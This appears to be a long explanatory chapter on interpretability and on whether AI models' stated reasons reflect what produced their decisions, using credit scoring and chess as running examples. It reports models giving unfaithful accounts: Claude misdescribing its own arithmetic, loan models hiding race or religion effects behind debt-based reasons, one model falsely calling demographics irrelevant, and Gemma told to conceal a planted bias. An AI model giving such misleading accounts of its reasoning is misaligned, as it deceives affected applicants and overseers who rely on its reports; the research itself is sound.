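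The grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions by themselves. They then studied prototypes, which are positions that illustrate a concept especially clearly, together with AlphaZero's choices and part of its tree search. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four improved, which is impressive given how much they already knew about chess. However, with only four people, it is hard to rule out ordinary practice as the cause.

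The grandmasters' improvement suggests that the prototypes share something people can learn, and therefore that AlphaZero's hidden states encode it. The improvement doesn't show that AlphaZero uses what they share to choose moves, since a student can learn a good rule from worked examples that the teacher solved another way. The grandmasters saw lines from the search as well as the positions, so they may have learned from the lines. Schut and colleagues also note that one plan may involve several concepts, in which case a grandmaster might have learned a mixture or only the easiest part.

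A grandmaster's description of the idea has the same limitation, and so would a language model's explanation unless someone checked it against the network.

Two further experiments could test whether the grandmasters had learned a factor that AlphaZero uses. Researchers could remove the concept's direction from AlphaZero's hidden states and see whether it still chose the same moves in the prototypes. They could also teach a second group of grandmasters with equally difficult positions and lines from AlphaZero's search, but choose the positions without using the concept. If removing the direction changed the moves, and the first group improved more than the second, that would be good evidence that the first group had learned such a factor. Those grandmasters could then show it to others through examples, even before anyone had named it.

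## Whether the internal evidence supports only one reading

A researcher might have a perfect record of SmartCredit's hidden states, run every intervention she can think of, and still find two accounts of Lucie's score that fit all her results. The accounts could disagree about what a hidden state represents, or about the steps that led from the file to the score. Equally accurate credit models can have different reasons, but the question here is whether a single model's internal workings determine what its reasons were.

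### Which link a state is about

Information about a chess position reaches a network through a chain of causes. A program turns the arrangement of pieces into a list of numbers, and the first layers turn the list into activations. If a later unit fires whenever the king is exposed, it also fires whenever the list has a certain pattern and whenever the earlier layers are in certain states. The unit might therefore be about the king, the list or the earlier activations, which is the same problem Fodor raised about the dog and the light reflected from it.

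Suppose a fault in the program lists a safe king as exposed. The unit fires, because the network receives only the list. We could say that the unit misrepresents the king or correctly represents the list, and we can't decide between these descriptions by measuring the unit. The choice matters to Lucie if another woman's unpaid bill has ended up in her file. The network's state is then inaccurate if it represents Lucie's debts, but accurate if it represents the figures in the file.

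Theories of content differ on such cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) discusses whether a state's content depends on its relation to inputs from the environment or to the system's behaviour. It also describes theories based on a match between the structure of a network's activity and the structure of something outside it. Such a match doesn't help much with the chess unit, because the list of numbers has nearly the same structure as the board.

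The network's behaviour helps more. Landau and Keren stress that a state's content depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, and the network uses this state to choose moves. A move wins because it suits the position of the pieces, so when the list and the board differ, the board determines whether the move succeeds. This is a good reason to say the unit is about the king.

### Forty more positions

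Fodor also raised the problem that a broad enough reading, such as "exposed king or bishop on the long diagonal", makes every mistake count as a correct response. Factors that always occur together cause a similar problem.

Suppose a unit fires in all 100 test positions where Black's king is exposed and White's queen is near it, and in none of 100 positions where neither is true. It could be responding to the king, the queen or both. To find out, a researcher composes 20 more positions where the king is exposed but the queen is far away, and 20 where the king is safe but the queen is near.

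| Fires with exposed king, distant queen | Fires with safe king, near queen | Readings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Exposed king |
| 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Near queen |
| 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Exposed king and near queen together |
| 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Either factor; danger to the king; exposed king, with 20 mistakes |
| 20 of 20 | 6 of 20 | Exposed king, with six mistakes; exposed king or something the six share |

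The first result would support the "exposed king" reading, though 20 positions are too few to rule out exceptions. A unit that failed to fire for 14 per cent of exposed kings would still have about a 5 per cent chance of firing in all 20.

If the unit fires in all 40 positions, the researcher has to look at what the network does next. Suppose that in the positions with a safe king, the unit's firing makes the network sacrifice a knight for an attack that works only against an exposed king. The network is then treating the king as exposed, and it is reasonable to call the unit's response a mistake. If the network instead brings up another piece to support the queen, one of the broader readings is better.

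If the unit fires in six of the positions with a safe king, she should check what those six have in common. Perhaps each has a bishop on a long diagonal. She can then compose more positions with and without the bishop. Each round rules out some readings, but the positions tried so far will always leave some factors unseparated. The factor that matters may also be one nobody has a word for, like S, the property that made the stop-sign detector's light blink.

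Under the rules of chess, some factors always occur together, so no position can separate them. For example, White can force mate in exactly the positions where Black can't prevent it, so a unit that represents one fact will fire in the same positions as a unit that represents the other. Some philosophers would count these as different contents, but in practice an explanation loses little by leaving the choice open. Similarly, if Lucie has been told that she owes more than she owns, she learns nothing new when told that her net worth is below zero. The choice between heavy debts and recent borrowing matters more, because she can have one without the other.

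### Thousands of accounts of one small network

Even if we knew what every state represented, we might not know which steps produced the output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough for a computer to check nearly every possible explanation. Their first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, with 18 connections in total. It learned a rule called XOR, which often controls a hall light with two switches, so that the light is on if exactly one switch is up.

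A network can compute in several ways whether to turn on a light when exactly one of two switches is up. It could check whether at least one switch is up and whether both are, then turn the light on if the first is true and the second false. Or it could check whether only the left switch is up and whether only the right switch is up, then turn the light on if either is true. The light behaves the same way under both methods, but the intermediate steps differ.

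The team used two strategies that interpretability researchers apply to larger models. In the first, they looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that still give the right answers on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits, then tried to label each unit in a circuit with a logical rule, such as "at least one" or "both", that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

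One unit can take two labels. Suppose its activation is 0 when two switches are down, 1 when one is up and 2 when both are up. The unit computes "at least one is up" if we count any activation above 0.5 as "yes", but "both are up" if we count only activations above 1.5. We then have to label the later units to fit the reading we chose.

The second strategy started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that could be carrying out their steps. The test was to change a step in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network and compare the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to match their steps to places in the network.

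These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit with one superfluous connection counts as a separate explanation, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that anyone can make a new circuit by adding a variable that doesn't contribute to the output. A circuit that works in isolation may also do little in the intact network. But two algorithms with different intermediate steps both succeeded. That conflict is real, and more data about the network wouldn't resolve it, because the team already had all 18 connections.

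Larger networks had more possible explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The number fell when they trained a network on several logical rules at once, at least up to four. A credit network that also set limits and planned repayments might likewise have fewer possible explanations than one that only returned scores.

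The evidence for large models is patchier because researchers can't enumerate every circuit in them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found circuits that had different parts but were interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable. The second result is more worrying for Lucie, since a bank's explanation might depend on how its analyst happened to set up the software. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models and found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, but less common when it was high.

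Internal evidence can still reveal differences between systems that behave the same way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 networks that had learned to say whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 always answered correctly, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

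### Matching any algorithm to any network

To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a mapping from the network's hidden states to the algorithm's steps. Suppose the bank claims that SmartCredit first computes whether an applicant is heavily in debt and then combines the answer with the rest of the file. A researcher can run the bank's algorithm on Lucie's file, but replace the answer about debt with the one the algorithm gives for a solvent applicant. She then runs the network on Lucie's file and replaces the part of the hidden state that, according to the mapping, carries the answer about debt with the same part from the network's run on the solvent applicant's file. The share of applicant pairs for which the two scores agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy, and the claim passes if they agree for nearly every pair.

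Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, because any algorithm then passes perfectly on any network, given five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences are. Every layer must keep enough information to tell any two inputs apart, and must have a possible state that would produce each output. The network must have enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and it must already give the right answers.

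The assumption about information fails for the first toy network, because its single hidden unit could have the same value for applicants with different debts. Sutter and colleagues show that the assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding.

The proof works because a complicated mapping can act as a codebook. Each hidden state identifies its input, so the mapping can translate the state into a code with one part for each step of the algorithm. When a researcher swaps in one part from another applicant, the result is usually a combination that no real applicant has. Whoever builds the mapping is therefore free to match that combination to a hidden state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

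*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* connects this to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Searle claimed that, on a naive theory of what it takes to run a program, the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern of its molecules would match the program's steps. Philosophers hoped to avoid this conclusion by adding causal requirements. The swap test is causal, but every algorithm still passes it when nothing limits the mapping.

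The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a mapping, so the team also tried to learn some. They used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The model has to complete each sentence with the recipient's name. The algorithm first works out the order of the names. With a complicated mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched language models of several sizes, even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. Linear mappings, which only rotate the hidden states, came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. The complicated mapping did badly when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training data.

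### Switching on an unused route

An intervention can also mislead by creating the effect it seems to find. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. Here x could be an applicant's debts and the output the number of points taken off. The first unit carries the debts but has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

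An applicant with debts of 1 has the hidden state (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in information from someone with debts of 5. Copying the third unit changes the output to 5, as expected. Copying the first and second units gives the state (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so those two seem irrelevant. But patching along the direction that combines them equally gives the state (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch uses information from the first unit, which does not affect the output, to activate the second, which is normally zero. As a result, the direction looks like where the network stores the debts.

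Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, an early language model, using the task with two names. They trained a direction to carry information about the order of the names, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A patch that removes more than 100 per cent reverses the preference on average. They tested patches in a block inside one layer, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and in the running total that the layer passes on.

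| What they patched | Block inside the layer | Running total after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything there | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that nothing reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Removing the part of the direction that nothing else in the model uses eliminated most of the effect in the block but left most of it in the running total. Makelov and colleagues count the direction in the running total as a genuine discovery.

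Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that in the three-unit example, even the direction of the third unit, which everyone accepts as the right one, fails the test used to identify an illusion. When the unread part of that direction is removed, patching moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5. They add that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they would report as finding nothing. In their view, these patches reveal facts about how the network's representations are arranged.

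The test does seem unreliable in the small example, and the low success rate is a fair point against the GPT-2 result. But a patch may reveal what a network could do rather than what it did. Lucie wants to know what produced her score, and a route that was inactive until a researcher switched it on didn't produce it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make a simpler comparison, between the effects of patching a learned direction and patching the whole hidden state at the same place. In six small language models, the direction had the larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one film review, patching the whole state at a verb produced 9 per cent of the effect of changing the entire input, while patching the learned direction produced 86 per cent. The whole state includes the direction, so the rest of the state must have counteracted it. Most of the excess vanished when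 they trained the directions to match a target effect instead of rewarding larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz say that their comparison distinguishes the places where an intervention works from the route the network itself uses, but doesn't determine which of these a researcher should care about. A researcher asking about a system's reasons has to care about the route.

### The price of ruling readings out

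Researchers can rule out the codebooks by allowing only simple mappings, but they then risk missing anything that a network stores in a more complicated form, and there is growing evidence that some networks do this. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear mappings in their own experiments but admit that they can't formally justify the preference. The way networks work partly justifies it. Each layer takes in the previous layer's output by multiplying and adding, so it can't directly use a code that takes eight layers to decipher, though several later layers together might.

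Probes need a similar check, because a powerful probe may memorise its training examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for this in 2019. In chess, a researcher could toss a coin for each arrangement of pieces around the king and train a second probe to predict the results. If the first probe detects exposed kings with 95 per cent accuracy, that isn't impressive when the second gets 90 per cent right on new positions with familiar arrangements, but it means much more when the second gets only 55 per cent. However, a probe too weak to memorise the coin tosses may also miss information that is there.

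Running the same search on an untrained network is another useful control, and it would have exposed the problem with the perfect matches in the experiment with names. It takes little extra work, but it shows only that training made a difference, which could be true under several rival readings.

The best test is to predict what will happen with new inputs that differ from the old ones in whatever may have produced the original result. The complicated mappings did well on unseen sentences with familiar names and failed only when the names changed. Tanyel and Ayvaz likewise found that ordinary held-out examples didn't remove the excess effects, because the new examples shared whatever caused them. For SmartCredit, a researcher might fit her mapping to one region's applicants and test it on another's. She has to avoid files so strange that the network itself behaves unpredictably.

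Even together, these tests may leave several possible readings. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends separate groups of variables for separate steps, penalties for mappings that ignore causal influences, and interventions on several variables at once. According to the paper, these measures reduce the problem of contrived mappings but don't eliminate it.

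One response is to stop looking for a single true account. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes constructive empiricism, the view that a theory need only get the observable results right. On this view, an engineer who wants to control a model could use features without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different things but make the same predictions. Neither constructive empiricism nor this comparison helps someone who wants to know whether her debts or her postcode lowered her score.

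### Whether people do any better

Philosophers have raised the same doubts about people. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since one is never present without the other. Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". She might mean a rule that agrees with addition on every sum she has done so far but gives 5 for larger numbers. Kripke's sceptic argues that nothing in her past behaviour or her brain rules this out.

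If those arguments work, a complete record of a person's neurons wouldn't determine her reasons either. But a loan officer uses her idea of debt when she refuses an applicant, plans her own budget and decides whether to lend money to her brother, and each use rules out some strange interpretations of that idea. SmartCredit's state for debt may only lower one number. The officer's reasons are therefore more determinate in practice than SmartCredit's, though even she may be unable to tell whether she visited her rich aunt out of fondness or for the inheritance.

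Externalists can accept most of these results because they never thought that hidden states alone determined content. But if heavy debts and recent borrowing always went together in the training records, externalists have no more basis than anyone else for choosing between the two readings, and should probably say that the state's content is unsettled.

Interpretationists are in a similar position, since Dennett allows that two interpretations may be equally good. They can also dismiss the codebook mappings for the same reason Dennett gives for not attributing beliefs to a lectern, which is that doing so adds no predictive power. Someone who builds a mapping by working out every answer in advance is no better able to predict the network than before.

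The results challenge realists most, because realists look for reasons in the hidden states themselves. But they don't need a unique account of the whole network. If every account that passes the tests includes a state that represents Lucie's debts and lowers her score, her debts were a reason whichever account is correct. If some accounts have a state for debts and others have one for debts relative to income, a careful realist can say that the size of her debts counted against her, without saying which of the two the network represents. If some accounts attribute her score to her debts and others to her postcode, the bank doesn't yet know why she scored 550.

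## Whether a model's stated reasons report what moved it

Suppose that Lucie's bank replaces SmartCredit with a language model. The model reads her application, writes a few paragraphs about her finances and finishes with "Reject". Those paragraphs are its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, and they might cite her debts. Before the bank copies that reason into her letter, it needs to know whether the reason is faithful to what produced the decision. A scorecard or a chess engine gives no stated reason to compare with what happened inside it. But if a separate program explained SmartCredit's scores in words, the bank would need to check those explanations too, even if the program worked from a sound attribution.

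An unfaithful explanation can still sound sensible. In post-hoc narration, the narrator gives a plausible account of a decision, and may well believe it, but the account isn't based on the process that produced the decision.

### Stockings and photographs

The best-known evidence of post-hoc narration comes from people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have had an effect when the researchers asked.

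Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by working out a sensible reason for them, much as an onlooker would. On this account, people are often right about their reasons because the sensible reason is often the real one. Someone who says she drank some water because she was thirsty is probably right, but she could have given the same answer without any special access to the cause.

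The stockings experiment leaves some doubt about whether the stated reasons were false. A shopper might really have liked the feel of the last pair, perhaps because it was the last one she touched. Position would then have affected her choice by giving her the reason she stated. A 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues removes this doubt. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps, a result the researchers called choice blindness. In the other cases, people explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited details, such as earrings, that couldn't have produced the original choice because only the rejected face had them.

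A language model has learned from an enormous number of human explanations, so it could probably produce a sensible reason for approving Lucie's loan as easily as one for refusing it. That makes narration possible, but showing that it happens requires comparing the model's stated reasons with what affected its decision.

### A sum explained the wrong way

Researchers seldom know both how a model reached an answer and how the model describes reaching it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) includes a case where they do. The researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's calculation of 36 + 59 through its hidden states and found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimate is in the 90s, a last digit of 5 means the answer must be 95.

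The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the routes they had traced did not work this way.

The school method does show that 95 is correct, so Claude justified its answer well but gave a false account of how it got there. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding.

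Claude gave this explanation after the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can be part of the calculation, because a language model takes its own earlier text as input. If Claude had written "carry the 1" before answering, the answer could have depended on those words, and the same explanation might then have been faithful.

### Two versions of one application

Nobody has a trace of a loan decision as complete as the one for 36 + 59. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) developed a test that doesn't need one. They write two versions of an application that differ in a single factor, such as the applicant's religion, and have the model decide on both. The test uses only the minority of pairs in which the decision changes.

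The researchers call a factor an "unverbalized bias" if the flips favour one version significantly more often than the other and the factor appears as a justification in the model's reasoning in no more than 30 per cent of the flipped cases. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair.

They check the first condition with McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. Suppose, with invented counts, that a model decides on 2,500 pairs. In 224 of them it approves only the version with a minority religion, and in 131 it approves only the version with a majority religion. The other 2,145 pairs get the same decision both times. The difference in approval rates is

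(224 − 131) ÷ 2,500 = 3.7 percentage points

If religion made no difference, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, and we would expect the 355 flips to split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

(224 − 131)² ÷ (224 + 131) = 8,649 ÷ 355 ≈ 24.4

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance 5 per cent of the time, and a result of 24.4 or higher less than one time in a million. The threshold has to be much stricter than 5 per cent, because a researcher who tests enough factors will find some that pass by luck. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the 5 per cent by the number of factors they test on each model. With 84 factors, the threshold is about 0.06 per cent.

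Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven language models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped.

In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. Claude approved one and rejected the other, and both times it discussed the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. It said the ratio was too serious a problem to overcome when it rejected the application, but that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the ratio when it approved the other.

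In a more striking pair of loan applications, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564 and asked for $115,486 to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan. Doubting the income is reasonable, so someone who read only the rejection would have no reason to suspect that race affected the decision.

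| Version approved more often | Models affected | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | Five of the seven | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Good English | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Minority race or ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

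Every effect of gender, race or religion in the loan task favoured women or minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for prejudice against these groups, but they have no direct evidence of this.

These effects are small, and most of the factors they tried did not meet both conditions. Of 152 factors for loans, they dropped 68 because Claude's ordinary reasoning cited them too often. Of the 84 they then tested, Claude cited 59 too often when its decision flipped and 22 had no clear effect, leaving three.

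### What the test can miss or mistake

To check the test, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B. In 40 cases, they instructed it to favour applicants with some feature and never mention that feature in its reasoning. The test found 34 of these secret biases (85 per cent) and got the direction right each time. In another 40 cases, they told the model to be open about its bias, and the test correctly excluded all of them.

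That is a good result, but the planted biases were much stronger than the natural ones, because the instructions told the model always to approve or reject based on the feature. The test is less sensitive to small effects. With 1,600 pairs, a fifth of which flip, and a threshold of 0.1 per cent, an effect has to be about 4.6 points for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The test would therefore miss many effects the size of Claude's preference about religion, and a model that passes may still have several of them.

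The two versions may also differ in more than the intended factor. A language model writes them, and in one pair meant to vary the prestige of an applicant's university, it replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. A preference for the first applicant could be a preference for the longer degree. Another language model checked the pairs for such problems and removed 42 per cent of the proposed factors across the study's three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions). Some flawed pairs probably remain. In the pair about religion, the applicant with a Hindu affiliation was named Miguel Garcia, and Claude might have responded partly to the unusual combination.

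Deciding whether the reasoning cites a factor takes judgment too. The researchers had a language model do this, and it agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 examples. It mostly erred by finding citations that people didn't see. These errors caused all six secret biases that the test missed, and they make the test more likely to miss an unspoken factor than to report one that isn't there.

Another problem with the test is that a model that dismisses a factor still counts as having cited it. Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes noted an applicant's demographic details and added that they were "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If those details did affect the decision, the statement was false, yet it would help Grok to pass. The shoppers who denied that position had influenced them would also have passed. The test detects reasons that a model leaves out, but detecting false denials requires a separate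 comparison of the denials with the flips.

A factor that passes every check may still not have been the model's reason. Religion may have changed how Claude weighed the debts without Claude treating it as a reason, much as position affected the shoppers' choices. Only internal evidence can show whether the model's hidden states represent a factor it didn't mention.

### Who was refused because of it

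Suppose Lucie's loan application mentions a majority religion and Claude refuses her the loan, citing her debts. She reads about the 3.7 points and wants to know whether Claude refused her because of her religion, but she can't determine that from the result for 2,500 applicants.

Part of the difficulty is chance. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same application can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version once with this randomness switched on, so some decisions would have flipped even if the two versions had been identical.

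If chance alone produced 131 flips in each direction in the invented counts, religion accounts for the remaining 93 of the 224 cases in which only the minority version succeeded. If Lucie's file was one of those 224, there is a 42 per cent probability that religion made the difference. If chance played no part, religion explains all 224 flips and also the 131 in the other direction, where a minority religion made the application fail, though both assumptions give the same 3.7 points.

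The bank could learn more by running Lucie's own file many times. Suppose Claude refuses her in 60 of 100 runs when the file mentions a majority religion and in 20 of 100 when it mentions a minority one, so her religion clearly affects her chances. If switching from the majority religion to the minority one never turns an approval into a refusal, then 20 of the 60 refusals would have happened anyway and 40 would not, so the probability that a given refusal depended on her religion is two-thirds. That probability describes her file, and she still can't be certain whether her religion changed the outcome of the run that decided her application.

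Lucie's debts may also have been a real reason. If Claude would have approved her with smaller debts, their size did count against her. But Claude might have accepted the same debts from an otherwise identical applicant of another religion. A letter that mentioned only the debts would be accurate but incomplete, and it would mislead her.

### Reasoning about one move and playing another

In the loan cases, the written reasons at least support the decision, but in some chess examples they don't. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, taught a small language model to play chess in two stages. The model first learned from examples. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote out its reasoning, chose an answer and received a reward that depended only on the answer.

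The researchers compared two kinds of example for the first stage. One gave a position and the best move. The other gave the best line of play for the next four to six moves, counting both sides' moves, and how much that line would improve or worsen the position. They added smaller amounts of other chess material to both.

Both models became much stronger after reinforcement learning. The model trained on best moves then played legal moves 98 per cent of the time, and the one trained on sequences did so 93 per cent of the time. But the best-move model's reasoning often had little to do with the move it played. In one case, the reasoning included a possible king move to f2 and the point that the rooks could be more active. The model then played b2 to b3, which didn't appear in the reasoning.

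To measure faithfulness, Dionisopoulos and colleagues had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read the reasoning for 400 positions and score from 1 to 10 how well the final move fitted it. They report that the best-move model became unfaithful during reinforcement learning, while the model trained on sequences mostly stayed faithful. Their overall quality measure averages the faithfulness score with two others, for how effective and how efficient the reasoning is.

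| Examples in the first stage | Quality before and after reinforcement learning | Legal moves as a share of those mentioned, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 5.0, then 2.2 | 48%, then 83% |
| Move sequences | 4.9, then 5.1 | 48%, then 88% |

The last column shows that the best-move model's reasoning came to mention far fewer impossible moves, even as its quality fell. This gain in accuracy didn't make the reasoning a better guide to the move the model chose.

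Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the best-move model had learned to find good moves within its hidden states but was poor at putting chess reasoning into words. It may have been trying to rationalise a move it had "already decided", which is plausible because the first stage had taught it to produce a move at once. The model trained on sequences had practised writing down what would happen next, so its text was better suited to helping it choose a move.

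The contrast is less clear in their smaller experiments. When the first stage used a quarter as much material, the quality score fell from 4.7 to 2.4 after training on best moves and to 3.1 after training on sequences. Training on sequences seems to have protected the reasoning fully only at the larger scale, and the researchers tested only one base model. The judge's faithfulness scores also matched human experts' scores imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.68 for one expert and 0.43 for another.

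A mismatch between the stated reasons and the move is strong evidence that the reasons did not produce the move, but a match is much weaker evidence that they did. If the model had chosen b2 to b3 in its hidden states before writing three sentences in praise of the move, the judge would still have given the model a high score.

### Correct steps and faithful ones

One remedy is to reward the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first taught two language models to analyse chess positions in a fixed format. The model lists candidate moves and what each one captures, predicts how play would continue and estimates the chance of winning. A program can check each claim against the rules of chess or analysis by the chess engine Stockfish. During reinforcement learning, the researchers rewarded some models only for the move and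 others for both the move and the correct claims.

After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the move, the models often contradicted themselves. An eight-billion-parameter version of Llama chose the move that its own analysis gave the highest winning chances 97.8 per cent of the time before this training, but only 31.2 per cent afterwards. A version also rewarded for correct claims did so 98.5 per cent of the time. Both trained versions found the best move in about 54 per cent of positions, so the contradictions did not make the model play worse. The other model, Qwen3-8B, showed a smaller decline, from 96.1 to 72.1 per cent, and rewarding correct claims again prevented the decline.

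The error in the estimated winning chances, on a scale from 0 to 1, followed the same pattern. For the Llama model, it rose from 0.346 to 0.732 when only the move earned a reward and fell to 0.286 when correct claims also earned one. Kim and colleagues found similar contradictions in school mathematics, where a small model trained only on final answers more often gave an answer that differed from the one its working reached.

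These improvements help anyone who wants to learn chess from the text. But the rewards depend on whether a claim is true, and a true claim may have had nothing to do with why the model chose the move. In the earlier puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6 so that a rook can give mate on h4. A model might write out the capture and the mate correctly but have chosen the knight move only because knights often succeed on g6 in similar positions. Its explanation would then be post-hoc narration, even though every claim in it would be rewarded.

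Faithful reasoning can also be wrong. Suppose a model overlooks a black knight guarding h4, writes that its rook will give mate there, and gives up its own knight for that reason. The text is faithful because it accurately reports the mistaken belief that led to the move. Someone investigating why a model fails would learn more from such a report than from a correct analysis that had no influence on the move.

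The fixed format does allow a better test. A researcher could stop the model just before it names its move, swap the winning chances it has written for its top two candidate moves, and let it continue. If it now plays the other move, its choice depends on what it wrote. If it still plays the original move, the near-perfect consistency Kim and colleagues found would come from analysis written to suit a decision the model had already made.

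### When the rationale causes the answer

Changing the text and watching the answer is a natural but sometimes misleading test of whether stated reasons matter. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) examined models that seem to guarantee faithful explanations by design. In these models, a selector reads a whole text, such as a film review, and picks out a few words, known as the rationale. A classifier sees only those words and decides whether the review is positive or negative. Since the classifier has nothing else to go on, the rationale must cause the answer, so many researchers had treated it as the explanation.

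Zheng and colleagues describe a selector that defeats this reasoning. It uses a hidden network to decide whether the whole review is positive. If it is, the selector passes only the first word to the classifier; if not, it passes the first two. The classifier soon learns that one word means positive and two words mean negative.

For a review that begins "This film", the rationale for a negative verdict would be "This film". Those words cause the verdict by any experimental test, since removing the second one changes it to positive. But they contain no criticism of the film, and the classifier would give the same answer for any other two words. An earlier network, which the rationale does not describe, made the actual decision.

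A bank's software could do the same with Lucie's file. A hidden network might decide by postcode, then send the final stage the word "income" for every approval and "income, debts" for every refusal. A refusal letter citing her income and debts as the reasons would list exactly what the final stage had received.

In that example, anyone who compared a few letters would notice the pattern. Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector can hide the pattern by choosing the three most positive words when the hidden network rates the film favorably and the three most negative when it doesn't. A reader would find the rationale entirely convincing, even though the selector chose the words to fit a verdict the network had already reached.

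They did not show that ordinary rationale models use codes like these, but they found that the selections were hard to understand. They replaced single words in reviews with words of similar meaning and looked at cases where the verdict stayed the same. In those cases, the rationale changed 33.5 per cent of the time in one model and 22.6 per cent in the other. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 right, about as many as they would have got by guessing.

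To rule out a code, a researcher has to change the wording while keeping the meaning, and also change the meaning while keeping superficial features such as length. If "This film" works as well as "truly awful", the meaning doesn't matter. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this kind on chains of thought by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly by task, and paraphrasing gave no sign that the models relied on a code in the wording.

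### How far to trust a chain of thought

Researchers trust chains of thought most when a task is too hard for the model to do without them. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a similar argument by Emmons and colleagues (2025), who distinguish text that is part of the computation from text that rationalises its result. A model that needs twenty written steps to plan something can't easily leave them all out, but it may be able to make a loan decision as soon as it has read the file. Even on a hard task, the steps the model has to write may omit something that influenced the answer.

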